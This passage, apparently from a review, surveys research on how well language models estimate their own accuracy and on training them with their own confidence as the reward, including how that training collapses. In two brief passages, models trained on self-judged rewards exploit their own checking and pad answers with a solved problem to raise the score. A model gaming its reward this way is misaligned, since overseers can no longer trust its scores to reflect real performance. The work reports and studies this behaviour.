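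With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated in the largest model (52 billion parameters), and answers that scored above 50% were right far more often than the average answer. Showing the model five of its own samples before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on short answers. Models of every size were better at judging answers written by smaller models. A model's own mistakes may be harder for it to detect because it assigns them relatively high probability.

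P(IK) worked well on the kind of question it was trained on and less well on other kinds. The table gives AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower Brier scores are better, and predicting 50% every time gives 0.25.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on four tasks |
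|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The four tasks are those in the first four rows, so GSM8K was new to both versions. After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities were far off. On story completion, it gave everything low scores and did worse than always predicting 50% would have.

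A model trained to predict its own accuracy might learn only which questions are hard for everyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models, A and B, to estimate P(IK), the probability that they know the answer to a question. The models had the same design but different training text. On trivia questions that only A answered correctly, A's average prediction was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On those that only B answered correctly, A's was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. Each model gave higher predictions on the questions it alone answered correctly, but only by an average of about six percentage points, even though the questions were chosen because the two models' results differed.

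### Accuracy and consistency

*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examined what such training teaches. The study used ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects, mostly sciences), MedMCQA (medicine) and its own arithmetic set. The models had to give their confidence before answering, as with P(IK), and answer without reasoning first. Some whole topics, such as ophthalmology in the medical set, appeared only in the test.

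For a question with $M$ options, let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives to option $i$, and let $c$ be the correct option. Yax and colleagues define

$$\text{accuracy} = p_c, \qquad \text{consistency} = 1 + \frac{1}{\log M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \log p_i$$

Consistency is one minus the entropy of the answer, scaled so that consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. It doesn't depend on which option is correct.

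Suppose a model puts 95% on one wrong option out of four and divides the other 5% equally. Its accuracy is $0.05/3$, or 0.017. The entropy is 0.253, and dividing by $\log 4 = 1.386$ gives 0.183, so consistency is $1 - 0.183$, or 0.82. If the 95% option were correct, accuracy would be 0.95 but consistency would still be 0.82.

The training added a simple readout of the hidden state at the end of the network and slightly adjusted the network itself. It rewarded predictions close to the original model's accuracy on each question. On the test topics, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards.

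Part of this increase may come from a change in how the researchers measured confidence. Before training, each model had to write a percentage, whereas afterwards the researchers read a number from the added output. The prompt for the written percentages also had no examples and omitted the chat format that instruction-tuned models expect, so 0.04 probably understates what one can learn by asking models for their confidence.

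### Which of the two the models learned

For Qwen3.5-9B, trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81) on medical questions, but more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84) in arithmetic.

On the medical questions, the model's predicted accuracy never fell below 25%, the rate for random guessing. Its real accuracy was close to zero on many of them, because it put nearly all its probability on a wrong option.

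A good predictor would behave this way if it knew how the model spreads its probability but not which option is correct. Suppose the answers are calibrated, so that an option with probability $p_i$ is correct with probability $p_i$. The expected accuracy is then

$$\mathbb{E}[p_c] = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i^2$$

With four options, this is at least 0.25, and like consistency, it rises as the probability becomes more concentrated. In the example with 95% on one option, it is 0.90, whichever option is correct. Yax and colleagues did not test this formula, but it would explain both the floor at 25% and the large overestimates when a model is confident but wrong.

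The other models showed a similar pattern. On the academic and medical questions, the correlation with consistency was on average 0.12 higher than the correlation with accuracy. In arithmetic, the correlation with accuracy was 0.27 higher.

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test resembles the training. The arithmetic test contained multiplications by a one-digit number, and the models had trained on easy additions and harder multiplications. Ophthalmology and philosophy are further from their training sets. When the researchers tested every model on every question set, models trained on arithmetic still followed accuracy in arithmetic but followed consistency everywhere else. Models trained on the other sets followed consistency even in arithmetic, so arithmetic itself doesn't explain the pattern.

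They found the same trend for individual questions. They measured how far each test question was in meaning from the 100 most similar training questions. The greater this distance, the closer the model's confidence was to its consistency rather than its accuracy (correlation 0.49).

Models' confidence followed consistency early in training. On the academic and medical sets, it later matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but not on the test topics, so the late improvement seems to be something like a memory of past results. Yax and colleagues compare it to the knowledge of an outside observer who has seen how well the model does in a subject.

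The readout might have copied consistency from the end of the network, where the answer probabilities are nearly ready, so the researchers repeated the training with the readout in the middle. The correlation between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but on the academic and medical questions confidence still followed consistency as strongly as before. In arithmetic, confidence had followed accuracy more closely than consistency, and that difference fell from 0.27 to 0.02. Information about consistency is therefore available well before the model produces an answer.

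If consistency is all that carries over to new subjects, training a model to predict its accuracy won't reveal the errors it makes confidently. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from the inside, because a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Tan and colleagues' results are more hopeful, since their probes still detected repeated errors moderately well after training on a different question set. The probes read the hidden state after the answer, which may contain more evidence, and the two sets of short factual questions may also have been more alike than philosophy and physics.

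Nearly all of the ten models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and the researchers compressed them to save memory. The models also had to pick an option without reasoning first. Working through a problem can reveal a contradiction or let a model check a calculation, which might give it evidence of an error that it would otherwise lack.

### Signs of correctness inside diffusion models

A diffusion model revises its predictions many times before it finishes. To find when its hidden states begin to indicate that the output will work, Chiu and Liu (2026), in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of LLaDA and Dream at seven points during generation. The tasks were writing structured data in JSON, GSM8K, the Python problems of MBPP, and the multiple-choice science questions of ARC-Challenge.

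The table shows AUROC for LLaDA, a diffusion model. The second column comes from a probe on Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model that was given only the prompt. The probe predicts whether LLaDA would succeed. The last column uses the average top-token probability over the remaining masks, at the step where it worked best. This is the same kind of score as first-step confidence.

| Task | Qwen probe, prompt only | LLaDA probe, first step | LLaDA probe, best step | Average top-token probability, best step |
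|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| MBPP | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

At the first step, LLaDA's hidden states predicted success barely better than those of a different model that had seen only the question. Chiu and Liu conclude that the early signal mostly reflects the prompt's difficulty. On the JSON tasks, they also started five attempts at each task, scored them after the second step and finished only the highest-scoring one. This did not improve the success rate (a gain of 0.0%), so the early score did not help choose between attempts at the same task.

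The signal grew as the models filled in their answers, especially on the three tasks that involve reasoning or code. Chiu and Liu caution that this growth may not be specific to diffusion, since other ways of refining an answer might also produce it.

The last column is the most direct evidence on whether the confidence behind the length peak also predicts correctness. That confidence predicts correctness only weakly to moderately, and the trained probe was better on every task. However, these results are for whole answers in spaces of 256 or 512 tokens, and they might differ for short gaps in existing code.

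Length accounts for part of what the probes detected. On the JSON tasks, a similar probe predicted whether LLaDA's output would be longer or shorter than the median with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.85 for predicting success. When Chiu and Liu compared only right and wrong outputs of similar length, the AUROC for success fell to 0.81 on the JSON tasks but did not fall on MBPP.

They also simulated selective generation, which abandons a task once the probe is at least 80% confident that it will fail. They report that this avoids 36% to 98% of "wasted compute". These savings probably refer only to the tasks that the method abandons, because they can't be a share of all computation. LLaDA gets 48.5% of the JSON tasks right, so saving 98% of all its steps would mean abandoning nearly every task. The probe would then be right about only half of the tasks, but they report that it was right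 about 73.5%.

Some of the abandoned tasks would have succeeded. On ARC-Challenge, the probe classified 79.6% of LLaDA's answers correctly, while predicting success every time would have been right for 78.2%. The simulation also used hidden states from finished runs and left out the computation needed to run the probe.

### Tests that reward guessing

A model with good information about its own accuracy may still guess when it is unsure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models learn to guess because most tests reward it. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

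They propose that the instructions state a confidence threshold $t$, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. For a model whose chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is three points. A model that is 80% sure expects to gain $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points by answering, while one that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6.

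The argument explains why models answer when they should decline. It doesn't explain why they would state high confidence in those answers, because under ordinary scoring a model could guess every time and state a confidence of 30% without lowering its score. Scoring rewards accurate confidence only if the score depends on the stated number, as the Brier score does. A model gets the best expected Brier score by stating its true chance of being right.

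Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a knowledge benchmark, AA-Omniscience, that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Scores run from −100 to 100, and zero means equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, GPT-6 Astra leads with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the scale suggests, it answered 24% wrongly and declined 9%, so it gave wrong answers to about three-quarters of the questions it didn't get right.

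### The stated confidence of newer models

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a commercial model is to ask for a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models this way on 200 new multiple-choice questions, some of which only someone who had been in a particular place could answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for choosing at random and stating 25% confidence.

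The Brier score also rewards being right more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so stating 82.7% confidence every time would have given it a score of $0.827 \times 0.173 = 0.143$. Its actual score was better, so its confidence varied usefully between questions.

Results on one task are a poor guide to results on another. In a chart-reading quiz from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.3%. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested how well models spot false or unsupported claims. Two GPT-6 models were clearly more overconfident than the group the paper calls decision models. Within that group, the choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence,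 while the choice of model explained only 15%.

Some models are overconfident and others underconfident on the same task. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated an average confidence of 43% and was right 5% of the time, while the Claude models were right more often than their stated confidence implied. Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more in 0.3% of its answers.

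A model can also be well calibrated on average but poor at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was only 0.1 points above its accuracy, but just 8.5 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models judged a writer's age. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to whether they were right or higher when they were wrong.

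Attempting a problem first doesn't always help a model judge its own accuracy. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence models stated before and after solving problems. Calibration generally improved afterward, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 became considerably worse calibrated on logic problems.

The opposite combination, poor calibration with useful ranking, appeared in a test on unsolved mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving in one or two sessions. After they removed those already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model worked on them for about three weeks and solved nine, with proofs in Lean.

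| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model's stated chances of success averaged 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3% of the conjectures. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. Still, its AUROC was 0.714, and four of the nine conjectures it solved were among the 17 with a stated chance of at least 75%.

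The model probably looks more overconfident than it is, because it chose only problems to which it gave high estimates. Any forecaster whose estimates contain random errors will look too optimistic on such a list. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 62% and 10%. The ranking is also uncertain, because there were only nine successes and some of the conjectures were closely related. One argument settled two of them, and another settled three.

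## What happens when confidence becomes the training reward

Training a model to predict its own accuracy requires questions with known answers. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to train models without known answers by rewarding confidence itself.

When researchers only measure confidence, the model doesn't change, and a high score may or may not mean a correct answer. Once training rewards confidence, the model can raise its score with or without improving its answers. A model that answered "7" to every question would agree with itself perfectly and could give every token a probability near 1. Rising confidence during training therefore doesn't show that accuracy is rising, so researchers have to check accuracy against known answers.

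### Three rewards that need no answer key

The methods below use reinforcement learning. The model writes several outputs for each problem, a rule gives each output a reward, and an update makes the better-rewarded outputs more likely. In ordinary training on mathematics, the reward is 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ of the $G$ outputs to one problem:

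$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Outputs with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and the others less likely. A penalty with weight $\beta$ discourages the model from moving far from its original version.

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) kept this procedure and changed only the reward. Their method, Intuitor, sets $r_i$ to the output's self-certainty, which measures how far the model's predictions are from making all tokens equally likely. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with seven outputs per problem, and compared three rewards. CRUXEval-O and LiveCodeBench test programming, which the training did not include.

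| Reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | CRUXEval-O | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4% | 67.3% | 23.6% | 9.3% |
| Known answers | 63.6% | 82.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% |
| Most frequent answer | 63.6% | 82.0% | 29.9% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 41.6% | 15.3% |

Self-certainty did slightly worse than known answers in mathematics and better in programming.

The reward for the most frequent answer comes from Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*. With $a_i$ as the answer in output $i$ and $\hat{a}$ as the winner of the vote, it is

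$$r_i = \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$$

The model trained on the test questions, without their answers. For each question, the vote was taken among 64 outputs, and 32 of them were used for training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH500 and from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA. The paper's headline gain of 211% is the relative increase on AIME 2024, or about eight more of the 30 problems solved.

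In the third design, the reward is low entropy. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, tested two versions, where $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for the $t$-th token:

$$r_{\text{seq}}(y) = \log p(y \mid x), \qquad r_{\text{tok}}(y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

The sequence and token versions of the reward both equal minus the entropy of the model's output distribution when averaged over its outputs, but they favour different outputs. The sequence version rewards outputs that are probable as a whole, while the token version rewards outputs along which the model has little uncertainty about the next token. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics and two programming benchmarks. Agarwal and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, one for mathematics and one for programming.

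| Reward | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 22.3% |
| Known answers (GRPO) | 42.1% | 25.4% |
| Agreement with other outputs | 40.7% | not applicable |
| Sequence log-probability | 41.6% | 26.4% |
| Low token entropy | 42.9% | 27.0% |

The researchers stopped training early based on results from a validation set. Validation normally relies on known answers, so the decision about when to stop probably used outside information, even though the rewards did not.

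### How training concentrates probability

The most convincing explanation for these gains is that models often favour the right answer without giving it reliably, and training moves more probability onto whatever they already favour. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this "sharpening" and defines it as any process that tilts a model towards responses that the model itself scores more highly. The paper argues that models can have hidden knowledge, meaning that a model's own score may identify good responses that are hard to find by sampling. Training does this search once, so that ordinary sampling finds those responses later.

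Reinforcement learning with a penalty of weight $\beta$ has a known optimum. If $p_0$ is the original model, $r$ is a fixed reward and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, it is

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

If the reward is the original model's log-probability, the optimum is proportional to $p_0(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$, the distribution that power sampling draws from. With $\beta = 1/3$, the exponent is 4.

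But Agarwal and colleagues' reward comes from the model being trained, and this removes the limit on sharpening. Writing out the reward and the penalty together gives

$$(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_p[\log p(y \mid x)] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_p[\log p_0(y \mid x)]$$

For any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, both terms are highest when the trained model puts all its probability on the original model's most probable output. Agarwal and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001. Training to the optimum would make the model always write that output, which may be empty or repetitive, so the gains depend on stopping well short of the optimum.

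The majority reward is easier to follow step by step. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that if the favoured answer has probability $p$, a complete update changes it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

This multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Each step of real training makes only part of this change. The table assumes that an update doubles the odds and that the vote always picks the most probable answer. It covers the two hypothetical questions used earlier to illustrate voting, one where errors are scattered and one where they concentrate on one wrong answer.

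| Updates | Scattered errors: right answer | Concentrated errors: right answer | Concentrated errors: favourite wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| 1 | 57.1% | 24.1% | 62.1% |
| 2 | 72.7% | 14.9% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 95.5% | 2.3% | 96.3% |

Average accuracy over the two questions rises from 37.5% to 48.9%, even though the model has nearly lost the ability to answer one of them. After five training updates, agreement is about 96% on both questions, so agreement no longer helps to tell which answer to trust.

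He et al. prove that this process ends with all the probability on the initial majority answer if the majority never changes and every update strengthens it. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems, with a log-probability reward. On 22 problems, the model only became more certain of its initial answer, right or wrong. On the other three, its answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

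Confidence may stop signaling correctness only slowly when it is used as the reward. Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty separated right from wrong answers to MATH500 better after Intuitor training than after training with known answers. But they pooled answers to different problems, so this separation may partly reflect which problems were hard.

### Gains beyond the initial majority vote

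Zuo and colleagues found that training can make a model more accurate than its initial majority vote. On AMC, another set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's single answers after training were on average more than 20 points more accurate than the original model's majority vote among 16 answers. Training could not have done this if it only sharpened the model's answers to each question separately.

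Part of this gain probably comes from the model learning to finish its answers. Before training, the same model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest. Its outputs on the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, its outputs averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were right. A model that does almost as badly on easy problems as on hard ones is probably failing for some reason other than the mathematics, such as not stopping or not stating its answer in the expected form. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a more extreme case, scored 0.2% on GSM8K because it answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense. Intuitor raised its score to 71.1%.

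A model can learn such habits even when the rewarded answers are wrong, and the habits carry over between problems. He et al. chose 32 training problems on which nearly all of the model's majority answers were wrong. Training on these answers still improved the model's results on AIME 2024 and AMC.

Zuo and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call "Lucky Hit". Early in training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards matched those that the correct answers would have given. Even when the majority answer is wrong, any different wrong answer still correctly gets no reward.

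This statistic can be high even when training reinforces a wrong answer. Suppose 17 of 100 outputs share a wrong answer, five are right, and 78 are wrong in different ways. The 78 correctly receive zero reward, so 78% of the rewards are correct. But training raises the probability of only the 17 outputs that share a wrong answer, and lowers the probability of all the others, including the five right ones.

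### Models that improve under random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 by 21.4 points, nearly three-quarters of the 29.1-point gain from rewarding matches to known correct answers. Zuo et al. and Agarwal et al. got some of their largest gains with the same model. Gains on this model are therefore weak evidence that confidence identified correct answers.

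Training on random rewards can produce gains, even though such rewards push each output up as often as down and so should have no effect on average. One proposed explanation is clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. A token with probability 0.9 cannot rise by 20%, so the upper limit never affects it. Clipping could therefore favour what the model already does, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes reasoning in the style of code. A rival study covered in the review calculates that this effect is too small to matter and attributes the gains to the strength of the model.

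Memorisation may also explain the gains. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Consistent with this, the gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

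The prompt also affects results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen-Math's score before training depends heavily on prompt format, which can make a later gain look larger or smaller. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), an OLMo-2 model received random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The outcome differed sharply with and without an added instruction to solve a maths problem, so the instruction may have elicited useful behaviour that random updates then reinforced.

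These results do not account for every gain from confidence rewards. When Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B random rewards in their own set-up, its performance fell severely. Intuitor also raised the MATH accuracy of OLMo-2, whose training data is public, from 30.2% to 37.2%, almost matching the 37.4% reached by training with known answers. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports a substantial improvement in the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model after about ten steps of minimising entropy on a single unlabelled example. That model was trained from scratch on text that excluded the test problems, so memorised test answers cannot explain the gain. But one example can hardly teach much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability.

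### How the training collapses

The gains usually reverse with longer training. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with the majority reward. At first, this matched or beat training with known answers. Then the model's answers kept agreeing more with one another while their accuracy fell. The team varied four training settings across five confidence rewards, and performance eventually declined under nearly every combination. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. Peize Ding's *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) recounts that *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) had already found the same divergence, and that in the extreme case the model gave the same answer to every problem.

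How a model fails depends on what the reward does not penalize. In He and colleagues' comparison, rewarding the probability of the whole output made answers too short, and rewarding low average entropy made them repetitive. Models trained with self-certainty or majority-voting rewards degraded more slowly.

Zhao and colleagues saw a different failure when they used a frozen copy of the original model to calculate the self-certainty scores. After about 100 updates, the model in training began adding a second, already solved problem to its answers. This raised its score, but its accuracy collapsed. The problem did not appear when the current model calculated the scores, but He and colleagues' longer runs suggest that scoring with the current model only delays the decline.

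The effect of internal rewards depends heavily on the starting model. *No Free Lunch* (2025) found that they could match or beat rewards based on known answers early in the training of base models but did little for models already trained to follow instructions. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, rewards based on known answers raised the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B from 40.6% to 52.0% on MATH500, while entropy rewards raised it only to 41.0% or 41.6%. Internal rewards can still help instruction-tuned models, since Zuo and colleagues raised the same model to 63.7% by training it on the test questions with the majority reward.

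He and colleagues suggest using the time to collapse as a test of a model. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from training with known answers. They define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those from known answers, so measuring it this way requires labels, although they say the test needs none.

### Why more problems can make it worse

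When He and colleagues trained every run for 600 steps of 32 problems each, training stayed stable on sets of 32 or 128 problems and collapsed on sets of 512 or more. With the largest set, 16,384 problems, the model saw each problem only about 1.2 times on average, so overtraining on individual problems can't have caused the collapse.

Peize Ding explains this with a simplified model of $N$ problems that each have two possible answers. Let $z_i$ be the log-odds of one answer to problem $i$ and $p$ its probability. With votes among three samples, the average push on that answer is

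$$F(z_i) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

which is positive if the answer is already the favourite. Training changes the log-odds at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2 \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} F(z_j)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The first term is the effect of parameters that matter only for problem $i$, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The second comes from a parameter that moves all answers the same way, such as a general preference for one of them, with strength $\lambda$. If half the problems favour each answer equally strongly, the pushes on the shared parameter cancel. But chance creates a small imbalance, and the imbalance grows as long as most problems are undecided, with probabilities between about 0.21 and 0.79. More problems mean that each takes longer to settle, which gives the imbalance more time to take over.

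A small Transformer behaved much as this predicts when judging whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. An ordinary network collapsed more often as the number of problems grew. A network built so that swapping the two halves always reversed its answer had no shared preference to amplify, and it never collapsed. Adding a shared preference brought the collapse back. No one has yet tested whether the same mechanism operates in large language models, and even in the small network, predictions made before training underestimated how often it collapsed.

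Ding also tried rewarding the network for giving the two answers equally often overall. The network stopped giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers followed a pattern unrelated to the task. Training can therefore be failing even when the answers are varied and confident.

### What the remedies add

Several remedies still use only the model's own outputs. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes the majority reward for discarding every answer but the winner, and uses the whole distribution of answers instead. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) replaces average self-certainty with comparisons between responses at several levels of certainty, and reports better results than earlier internal rewards. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in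 Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the leading answer's share of the votes on each problem and how often the leader has recently changed, in order to intervene before a correct minority answer disappears. None of these signals can reveal a wrong answer that has led the vote steadily from the start.

Outside information can help keep training from rewarding popular wrong answers. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared training that rewards the model's majority answer on every problem with a version that left out problems whose majority answer was wrong. The unfiltered version soon deteriorated and the filtered one stayed stable, so wrong majority answers were the main cause of collapse in that experiment. Perfect filtering requires knowing every correct answer, so the paper proposes getting true labels for some of the problems. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement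 Learning* (2026) checks answers with a tool, which can overturn a popular wrong answer before training rewards it.

Some tasks are much easier to check than to solve. He and colleagues used one such task, Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model judged its own solutions, and those judgements served as the reward. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checking, but they recovered, and true performance kept rising. An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. This result may not carry over to questions where a model can check an answer only by solving the problem again.

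Zhao and colleagues also tried combining confidence with known answers. Averaging the two kinds of advantage gave 63.2% on MATH500, slightly below the 63.6% from known answers alone. One pass through the training problems with self-certainty followed by one with known answers reached 67.2%, compared with 64.4% for two passes with known answers, a difference of 14 problems out of 500. They suggest that the self-certainty pass makes the model's reasoning more coherent, which helps the later training identify and reinforce correct solutions.
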